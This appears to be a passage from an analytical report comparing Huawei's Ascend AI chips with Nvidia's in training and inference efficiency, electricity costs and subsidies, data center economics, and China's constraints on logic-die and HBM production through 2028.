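Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA software for almost twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often find it unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to help them move their programs from CUDA.

The clearest failure was at DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In the formula, the share of peak speed achieved was effectively zero, so adding chips would not have helped.

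With the publicly available setup, the Shenzhen institute's chips reached 11.67 percent of their peak speed. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that better division of the work, better coordination with the servers' ordinary processors and faster low-level code raised this to 34.22 percent, which is equivalent to having almost three times as many chips.

Much of the lost time came from sparse attention, a method DeepSeek uses so that its models draw on only the most relevant parts of a long text. Sparse attention took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, because the chips were mostly fetching scattered data while their arithmetic units sat idle. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept those units more than 90 percent busy. Huawei's chips can therefore run standard calculations efficiently but do badly on a new model design until someone rewrites the code for it.

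The institute used an AI agent, AuraKernel, to help with this rewriting. If such agents keep improving, they could reduce one of Nvidia's main advantages sooner than human programmers would. The Ascend 950 may help too because, unlike earlier Ascend chips, it supports the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses.

### Training large models on Chinese chips

Large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible despite DeepSeek's failure, because other organizations have done it. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly released the first language model trained entirely on domestic hardware in January 2024. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), from China Telecom and Huawei, describes a family of models with 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters, all trained on Ascend chips. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained on 128 Ascend 910Bs in about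 28 days, with jobs that resumed within minutes after a failure.

The largest reported training run produced *LongCat-2.0*, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the Chinese delivery company Meituan released at the end of June 2026. According to its model card, Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using "AI ASIC superpods", and never had to go back to an earlier version because of a failure. In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test. Google reported 54.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic reported 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

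The hardware is less certain. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* and The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* both report 50,000 domestic chips, and the latter quotes the company on its "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster." But XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that Meituan has never named the chip, and traces the figure of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs to Chinese media and to outside guesses based on details such as the chip's memory size and network speed.

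A rough calculation suggests that Meituan used its chips inefficiently. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan says the training took "millions of accelerator-days." If that means at least two million, each chip averaged at most 58 trillion operations per second, or about 8 percent of the 910C's peak. If Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator, the share would be about 16 percent. The estimate leaves out some of the work of processing long texts, so the true share was probably a little higher.

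Each B300 in the *Beam Model Technical Report* averaged about 405 trillion operations per second, as much as seven of Meituan's chips at 58 trillion each. The figures come from different models, so this ratio is only a rough guide. Based on peak speeds, about three 910Cs would match one B300, which is less than half as many.

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training when they can get them. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

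### Running models on Ascend chips

That division of labor suits the Ascends. Chips answer a request in two stages. In the prefill stage, they process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In the decode stage, they write the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters for each one.

Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and stores each parameter in one byte. The chips must read 40 GB from memory per token. A B300 reads 8 TB per second, so it takes 5 milliseconds. An Ascend 950DT reads 4 TB per second and takes 10 milliseconds, but two sharing the work take 5. For this kind of work, two 950DTs can therefore replace one B300, using about 1.7 times the power. If the chips were compared only on how fast they calculate, replacing one B300 would take five or more 950DTs.

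This ratio is a best case for the weaker chips. Operators usually process many requests together so that each read of the parameters serves more than one request. Larger batches require more calculation per byte read, which shifts the advantage back toward Nvidia.

The other version of the new chip, the 950PR, is much worse at decoding because it reads memory at only 1.6 TB per second. Huawei probably gave it a slower, more plentiful kind of memory because HBM is scarce. It would take five 950PRs to match the memory bandwidth of one B300. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, where memory speed matters less, so a data center could use both versions, running each request's prefill on the 950PR and its decoding on the other.

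The most detailed published results come from Huawei itself. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix system, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decoding. They compared their results with published ones for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 5,655 | 1,943 |
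| H100 with the SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's own service | 4,026 | 1,850 |

Each Ascend produced about 90 percent as many tokens as an H100 in both stages, so about 1.1 Ascends could replace one H100. The decoding result is unsurprising, since the 910C's memory is almost as fast as the H100's. The Ascend version of the model also scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests. But Huawei's engineers tuned only the Ascend system, and the H100 system handled larger batches. The H100 was also already a generation old, so the results don't show how CloudMatrix compares with Blackwell.

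The Ascend chips produced fewer tokens overall when they had to answer each user faster. At about 50 milliseconds per token for each user, a chip produced 1,943 tokens per second across all users. When Zuo and colleagues required less than 15 milliseconds per token, it produced only 538 per second because it could serve fewer users at once.

Customers without Huawei's engineers may do much worse. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu had to make twelve corrections to Huawei's software, turn off several features meant to make the models faster, and use a separate program to restart the system after crashes. With one of the models, total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when more were added.

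Both models gave correct results in the end. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable, but that most of the cost of using it comes from engineering work rather than buying the chips. The study covers only one server and one version of the software, and Yu chose models that use the software's least mature features. The study is therefore better evidence of the trouble a new customer can expect than of how fast the chips can run.

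### When substitution works

Replacing strong chips with weaker ones works best for serving many users who can tolerate a short wait. An operator can then add separate groups of chips that don't need to communicate with each other. Each group must still be large enough to hold the model and have software adapted to it. Under these conditions, as few as two 950DTs can replace one B300, using as little as 1.7 times the power.

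Weaker chips can also be used for training, but the penalty depends heavily on the software. The table shows what a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about ten times LongCat-2.0's, would need to finish in 90 days. It uses the shares of peak speed reported for the B300 and the 910C, and also includes a B300 cluster as efficient as the Shenzhen institute's best result.

| Chip | Share of peak speed | Chips needed | IT power |
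|---|---|---|---|
| B300, matching the best Ascend result | 34% | 16,700 | 36 MW |
| B300, as in the Beam run | 18% | 31,800 | 68 MW |
| Ascend 910C, after tuning | 34% | 50,000 | 75 MW |
| Ascend 910C, before tuning | 12% | 146,500 | 220 MW |

A well-tuned Ascend cluster would need only slightly more power than the B300s in the Beam run, because those B300s ran at such a small fraction of their peak speed. The cluster would need three times as many chips and about twice the power to match equally well-tuned B300s. An untuned Ascend cluster would need nearly nine times as many chips and six times the power to match those well-tuned B300s. A run across 50,000 Ascends would probably reach less than 34 percent of peak speed, because it would have to use the slower links between CloudMatrix systems.

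The worst case in the table needs only 220 MW, about as much as the largest known Chinese campus has today. A Chinese company with 50,000 Ascends and good software could therefore train a model well beyond LongCat-2.0 without straining the power supply. Matching the largest American training runs is harder, because they can use several hundred thousand of Nvidia's best chips.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. At that ratio, replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips would take 1.75 million Ascend 950s and about 3.1 GW of IT power. China could easily generate that much electricity, but Huawei has to make more chips to match each new Nvidia generation.

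## What inefficient chips cost to run

China can afford the extra electricity that weaker chips use, as the fourth premise of the offset argument holds. At Huawei's Horinger campus, electricity makes up about 6 percent of the yearly cost, because the chips and buildings cost much more. But if electricity is such a small part of the cost, making it cheaper does little to help weak chips compete.

A low electricity price does not guarantee that a developer can soon get a connection for hundreds of megawatts. An American developer may find a low rate from a utility that can't supply a new site for years.

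### Electricity prices

Electricity in Inner Mongolia is cheap by both Chinese and American standards. Data centers in Ulanqab pay 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour (kWh), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) puts the low end at 0.35 yuan. In Hohhot, the regional capital, which includes Horinger, the price is about 0.36 yuan, according to Inner Mongolia Daily (2026).

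Power costs more on the coast. In the outer parts of Guangdong, a large data center that runs steadily and buys through the grid company at 220,000 volts would pay about 0.52 yuan per kWh on average, according to the province's official price list for April 2026. The rate ranges from 0.21 yuan at night to 0.87 yuan in the afternoon. A monthly charge of 26.1 yuan for each kilowatt of peak demand adds about 0.04 yuan per kWh. Companies that buy directly from generators may pay less.

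American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kWh in August 2026, and commercial customers 14.47 cents, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The commercial figures include data centers, and EIA attributes much of the growth in Virginia's commercial sales to them. But the figures also include shops and small offices, which pay more per kWh because they buy little power and take it at low voltage, so the industrial price is probably closer to what a large data center pays.

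US industrial prices vary widely by region. Customers in Texas pay 7.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Million Dollar Way (2026), a blog that reproduces EIA's state figures. Those in New England paid 16.28 cents in 2024, according to EIA's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector*. The table converts Chinese prices at 6.72 yuan to the dollar and includes Guangdong's monthly charge.

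| Region | Type of price | US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | data centers, 2026 | 4.5–5.2 |
| Hohhot | city price, 2026 | 5.4 |
| Outer Guangdong | large users, April 2026 | 8.3 |
| Texas | industrial, early 2026 | 7.25 |
| United States | industrial, August 2026 | 9.64 |
| United States | commercial, August 2026 | 14.47 |
| New England | industrial, 2024 | 16.28 |

Electricity in Hohhot costs 44 percent less than the American industrial average but only 26 percent less than in Texas, and electricity in Guangdong costs more than in Texas. China's price advantage therefore depends on building data centers inland. That advantage may be growing, because American industrial prices rose 7.3 percent in the year to August 2026. In Virginia, the average price for all customers rose 26.3 percent in the year to February, according to Facilities Dive (2026).

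Some claims overstate the savings. Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab's prices can save a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan a year. Such a site uses about 8.8 TWh a year, so for the saving to be that large, power elsewhere would have to cost about 0.9 yuan per kWh, more than Guangdong charges even on an ordinary afternoon. Compared with Guangdong's average price, the saving is about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million, a year.

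### Subsidies for Chinese chips

In early November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centers. Deccan Chronicle's *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* reported that the subsidies were meant to help companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Several technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of using chips from Huawei and Cambricon, most of which are less efficient than Nvidia's, according to Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips in September (Semafor, *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills*, 2025). It also ordered state-backed data centers to replace foreign AI chips with Chinese ones, according to MLex's *China's AI push banks on cheap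 power to offset chip-efficiency gap* (2025).

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered electricity discounts only to data centers that used Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, the discounts brought the price down to about 0.4 yuan per kWh. Some data centers also received cash worth about a year's running costs.

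A 50 percent discount on electricity more than offsets the cost of the extra power these companies needed. Switching to Chinese chips reportedly raised their power use by 30 to 50 percent compared with the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. That increase would have raised a 100 million yuan electricity bill to between 130 and 150 million, and the discount would cut it to between 65 and 75 million. But Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much more efficient than the H20. A company that needed 2.5 times as much power as it would with Blackwell would still pay 25 percent more, even with the discount, than a Blackwell user paying full price.

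It is unclear how many data centers got the full discount. If a 50% discount brought the price down to 0.4 yuan, the original price was about 0.8 yuan, more than twice Hohhot's 2026 price. Inner Mongolia Daily attributes Hohhot's low price to a power-trading system and mentions no subsidy.

Local government support disclosed in 2026 looks smaller. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for computing vouchers and 20 million for AI model vouchers (Lian 2026). Halving the electricity bill at Horinger alone would cost about twice the whole fund. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, offers computing subsidies and rewards for electricity use (Zhang and Xu 2026). Inner Mongolia's draft rules of June 2026 give computing facilities priority for shared lines that bring wind and solar power directly to several customers, which could help with access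 as well as price.

### Electricity's share of the cost at Horinger

A data center's yearly cost consists mainly of its capital cost, spread over the years it is in use, and its electricity:

yearly cost = capital cost ÷ years of use + IT power × 8,760 hours × price of electricity

Horinger has 170 MW of IT power. Running at full power all year, it would use 1.49 TWh, which would cost about $74 million at 5 cents per kWh. Epoch AI estimates the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $1.28 billion a year over five years. Electricity would then be 5.5 percent of the combined yearly cost, and halving its price would save $37 million a year, or 2.7 percent of the total.

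Cooling and electrical losses could raise the electricity bill by 20 to 40 percent, which would bring electricity's share of the total cost to between 6.5 and 7.5 percent. That share would be lower if the chips ran below full power or if the total included interest and staff.

Cao Zhanwei, who directs a business service center at Horinger, gave a much higher figure, saying that electricity accounts for 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs (Yuan and Guo, 2026, *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge*). But operating costs exclude the purchase of chips and buildings. If the $74 million for electricity is 65 percent of Horinger's operating costs, those costs total about $115 million, less than a tenth of the yearly capital cost. Cao's figure is more relevant to a landlord whose tenants supply their own chips.

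The capital estimate is less certain than the electricity bill. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at every stage, including the planned building with newer chips. Its figures for VNET's campus at Ulanqab give the same ratio. This suggests that Epoch AI estimates cost from a site's power, not from the prices Huawei charges. Electricity would be 10 percent of the yearly cost if Horinger cost half the estimate, and 19 percent if it cost a quarter of it.

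### An American site with Nvidia chips

The table compares Horinger with a hypothetical American site that has the same IT power and is as efficient as Colossus 2. At Epoch AI's $30 billion per gigawatt, the American site would cost $6.1 to $7.1 billion, depending on its cooling, so the table uses $6.4 billion for both sites. The table leaves out power for cooling.

| | Horinger | American site with Nvidia chips |
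|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 170 MW |
| Computing power (H100e) | 81,000 | 200,000 |
| Capital cost per year | $1,280 million | $1,280 million |
| Price of electricity per kWh | 5 cents | 9.64 cents |
| Electricity per year | $74 million | $144 million |
| Electricity's share of cost | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Saving if the price halved | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Electricity per H100e per year | $920 | $720 |
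| Total cost per H100e per year | $16,700 | $7,100 |

Horinger pays about half as much per kWh, but its chips use 2.5 times as much power for the same computing, so its electricity costs 28 percent more per H100e. Weijin Research reached a similar result when it compared Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 system. Its numbers put China's electricity cost per calculation at 140 percent of the American cost, or 40 percent more. The translation ruima published in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* says "about 140% more", but ruima's summary states the figure correctly. Halving Horinger's electricity price would lower its cost to $460 per H100e and reverse the comparison in the table.

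The difference in total cost is much larger. Even with free electricity, Horinger would cost about $15,800 per H100e per year, more than twice as much as the American site. Horinger could match the American site while paying for electricity only if it cost about $2.5 billion to build, 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate. The price of Huawei's chips therefore affects the result far more than the price of power does.

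The extra electricity that inefficient chips use still costs little by the industry's standards. Matching Colossus 2's June 2026 computing power with chips like Horinger's would cost China about $600 million a year more in electricity than using chips as efficient as Colossus 2's. Goldman Sachs expected China's technology companies to invest about $70 billion in data centers in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China and America's AI war isn't just about compute, it's about energy*. The extra electricity would cost less than 1 percent of that.

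### What access to power is worth

A delay costs far more than expensive electricity. If a company has bought $6.4 billion of chips and buildings and can't switch them on, each idle month wastes about $107 million of capital, which is more than Horinger spends on electricity in a year. If the American site in the table paid twice the average industrial price for electricity, its total yearly cost would rise by only 10 percent, about the cost of five or six idle weeks.

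American companies are already short of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company has AI chips it can't use for lack of power. The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build (cited in Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects American grid operators to serve only about 28 percent of the more than 1,000 GW that data centers have requested (cited in Li, 2026, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*), though many of those requests are speculative.

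Chinese developers have easier access to power than American ones. According to ruima, the investment bank Macquarie estimated that through 2030 China's AI industry would need 1 to 5 percent of the power China added in the previous five years. The equivalent figure for the United States was 50 to 70 percent.

Access to electricity saves a company the most money when it already has chips to install. A data center that sits idle without chips wastes only the cost of the building, which is much less than the cost of the chips. Trivium China expects China's cheap, plentiful power to speed up data center construction sharply once the chip shortage ends.

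### How old a chip can be

Older chips use more electricity for the same work, and at some point the electricity alone costs more than new computing capacity would. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that a year's electricity for the same amount of computing cost about $240 with 7 nm chips, $620 with 16 or 12 nm chips and $2,320 with 28 nm chips. For the 28 nm chips, the oldest of these, a year's electricity cost about five times what a factory charged to make the chip.

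Khan and Mann also added the cost of designing, packaging and testing a chip, which brought the total to about $740 at 28 nm. A finished AI chip sells for far more because the price also covers memory and profit. Electricity therefore made up a much larger share of the cost in their calculation than it does at Horinger.

Khan and Mann's ratios are still useful for a rough update. Horinger's 7 nm chips use about 2.1 kW per H100e. If the ratios hold, 14 nm chips would need about 5.4 kW and 28 nm chips about 20 kW. The last column of the table assumes that a new hall with cooling and power equipment costs $10 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. All costs in the table are per H100e per year.

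| Process node | IT power per H100e | Electricity at 9.64 cents | Electricity at 5 cents | Electricity at 2.5 cents | New hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2.1 kW | $1,800 | $900 | $500 | $1,400 |
| 14 nm | 5.4 kW | $4,600 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| 28 nm | 20 kW | $16,900 | $8,800 | $4,400 | $13,300 |

Running 7 nm chips costs well below the $7,100 a year for computing on new Nvidia chips. At 14 nm, a new hall and electricity at 5 cents cost about $6,000 a year, which leaves $1,100 to pay for the chips. Very cheap power makes a real difference to new 14 nm chips, since free electricity would leave $3,500.

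With 28 nm chips, electricity at 5 cents costs more than computing on Nvidia chips, even if the 28 nm chips are free. Free electricity wouldn't justify building a new hall, which alone would cost almost twice as much as computing on Nvidia chips. But Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia chips. Compared with Horinger's $16,700, new 28 nm chips could be barely worth buying if electricity were free and the chips were very cheap.

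If a company already owns the chips and the hall would otherwise stand empty, only the running cost matters. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip from 2017, needs about 3.5 kW per H100e, based on the listed power of Nvidia's eight-chip servers. At 5 cents per kWh, its electricity costs about $1,500 a year per H100e, so it is still worth running. The P100, a 16 nm chip released a year earlier, needs about 19 kW per H100e because it lacks the V100's special circuits for multiplying matrices. Its electricity costs about $8,200 a year per H100e at 5 cents and $4,100 at half that price. Very cheap power could bring P100s back into use, along with the more efficient 28 nm chips.

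Apart from electricity bills, American operators have a reason to retire V100s where power is scarce, because the old chips take up power capacity that new ones could use. A megawatt can run about 290 H100e of V100s or 1,175 H100e of the chips at Colossus 2. Operators in parts of China, where power and data center space are plentiful but new chips are scarce, can keep the old ones running. Jensen Huang's claim that old chips are good enough where power is nearly free is therefore reasonable for the V100.

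Old chips also have little memory. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 50 V100s with 32 GB each, or six B300s. They add little computing power, too. A hundred thousand V100s would have the combined peak speed of about 12,600 H100s, less than a sixth of what Horinger has now.

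## Whether China can make enough chips to use its power

China doesn't make enough AI chips to use more than a small part of its spare power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Running all of them would take roughly 2 to 3 GW of IT power, which is about as much generation as China added every week or two in 2025. The fifth premise of the offset argument, that China can get enough weak chips, is therefore the weakest of the five, at least for chips made in China. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the component in shortest supply.

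### What goes into a chip

An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of HBM. SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's newest chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are starting to supply HBM. Packaging companies then mount the parts side by side on an interposer, a thin base with dense wiring. A shortage of either part holds up the finished chip:

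finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip, good memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Packaging is China's strongest step in chipmaking, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's packaging yield, the share of packages that work, is 80 percent.

Packaging will get harder, though. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Larger packages fail more often, and each failure wastes more silicon.

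### Logic dies without EUV machines

Leading chipmakers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nm. Because this wavelength is too long to print the finest lines in one exposure, SMIC must build up a single layer from several exposures. The method works, but it takes longer, costs more and leads to more errors.

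SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026) describes N+3 as comparable in density to TSMC's older N6 process, but slower and less efficient than modern processes.

Yield falls quickly as dies get larger:

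share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12 percent. Huawei used smaller dies in the Ascend 950. By the same formula, its 400 mm² dies would have a yield of about 35 percent, compared with 18 percent for the 665 mm² dies of the 910C. At those yields, a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints its dies, would provide enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. The 950 is slower by Epoch AI's measure, but Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making 950s.

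Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced logic chips differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a report by the newspaper Nikkei that China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

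Even the lower estimate leaves Huawei enough wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only a fifth of the dies made for Cambricon, a competitor of Huawei, work. At that yield, each wafer would supply about 28 working dies, enough for 14 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million chips of this type in 2026. That would take about 6,400 wafers a month, a third of the lower estimate. Huawei also started with a stock of dies. According to Patel and colleagues, it had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in violation of export controls, and SMIC was on course in 2025 to make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

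Other analysts see logic chips as the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. TrendForce expects a shortage of advanced capacity at SMIC to slow Cambricon's growth. These accounts are compatible with a memory shortage at Huawei. Phone chips and AI chips compete for the same wafers, and a smaller company may run out of wafers while Huawei runs out of memory. If logic chips are scarcer than Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's output will be lower than Epoch AI's forecast, and less power will be needed.

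### Why memory is scarcer than logic

HBM is made from ordinary memory dies, called DRAM. The manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through each die, fills them with metal to carry signals, and stacks eight or more dies on a base die that handles data going in and out. Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* concludes that CXMT's existing DRAM process is good enough for HBM3, the generation of memory in the original H100. Chinese toolmakers can supply most of the etching and deposition equipment that US controls cover, and the controls don't cover the machines that bond the dies together. CXMT's difficulty is making the process work reliably.

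Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that only 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies pass testing before stacking and that 70 percent of stacks survive the later steps, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Taller stacks are harder to make. If stacking caused all of the 30 percent loss and every layer carried the same risk, each layer of an eight-layer stack would succeed about 95.6 percent of the time, and a 12-layer stack would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

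CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. It makes huge amounts of ordinary memory, and a worldwide shortage lifted its operating margin to about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns more money. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and to use about 30,000 of them for HBM. Its stock market prospectus doesn't mention HBM.

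China's AI chipmakers could manage without CXMT's HBM while they had stockpiles of foreign HBM. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. China accumulated 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

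Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of it, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, that production used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

Prices and sales practices in late 2026 point to a severe shortage. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is close to the $40,000 Epoch AI gives for a B300, a chip with almost seven times the 4-bit speed. Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) reports that Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own HBM. In September, Huawei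 admitted that it couldn't meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

By August 2026 CXMT was producing small quantities of HBM3E, a generation beyond HBM3, and planned to expand in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. But Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

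### An Ascend 950 without HBM

Huawei responded by splitting the Ascend 950 into two products with the same logic dies. The 950DT has HBM-class memory. The 950PR, which entered mass production first, probably has a version of LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones and laptops. At the start of 2026, CXMT was already making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of chips, but very little HBM.

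Huawei hasn't confirmed this. Epoch AI infers it partly from the memory speed, which is half that of the older 910C, and partly from a picture said to show the chip. In the picture, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM, which needs very short connections.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt. Memory speed matters less there, so Huawei can save its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for chips that generate answers or train models. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for running leading models at large scale, but Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use it.

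### Huawei's 2026 output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production by adding up the chips that each source of memory can support. The unit counts in the table are Epoch AI's, as are the ratings used to calculate computing power, about 0.5 H100e for each 950 and 0.76 for each 910C. The IT power figures are based on assumed values of 1.8 kW for each 950 and 1.5 kW for each 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Computing power (H100e) | IT power |
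|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.35 GW |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM left from earlier years | 430,000 | 326,000 | 0.65 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.43 GW |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.14 GW |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 866,000 | 2.6 GW |

The total is slightly below Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100e. Fewer than one in six of these chips have Chinese-made HBM, and given Downing's report, the share may be even lower. The number of 950PRs comes from a news report of Huawei's plans, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative. The overall total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

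Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, and its average chip is less than a sixth as fast, so its total computing power would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. That share rises to 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

### Chinese memory alone, to 2028

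Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. The method has four steps:

1. Take SemiAnalysis's estimates of the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.
2. Allow five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip.
3. Assume that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other chipmakers claim more, and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT's.
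4. Divide the usable memory by the amount each chip needs, and multiply the number of chips by their speed.

Wafers that CXMT starts in the autumn of 2026 become AI chips in 2027, so its rapid growth late in the year adds nothing to 2026 output. Epoch AI says its 2026 estimate falls by a factor of four when it accounts for this delay and treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates.

Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce about 0.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 it would produce the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That is about eight times as much as Chinese HBM supports in 2026, but only slightly more than Huawei produces in 2026 with memory from all sources. China's memory makers will therefore need about two years to replace the stockpiled HBM, smuggled HBM and slower memory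 that Huawei relies on now.

Epoch AI splits the gap between the two companies into two factors:

gap in computing power = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
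| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

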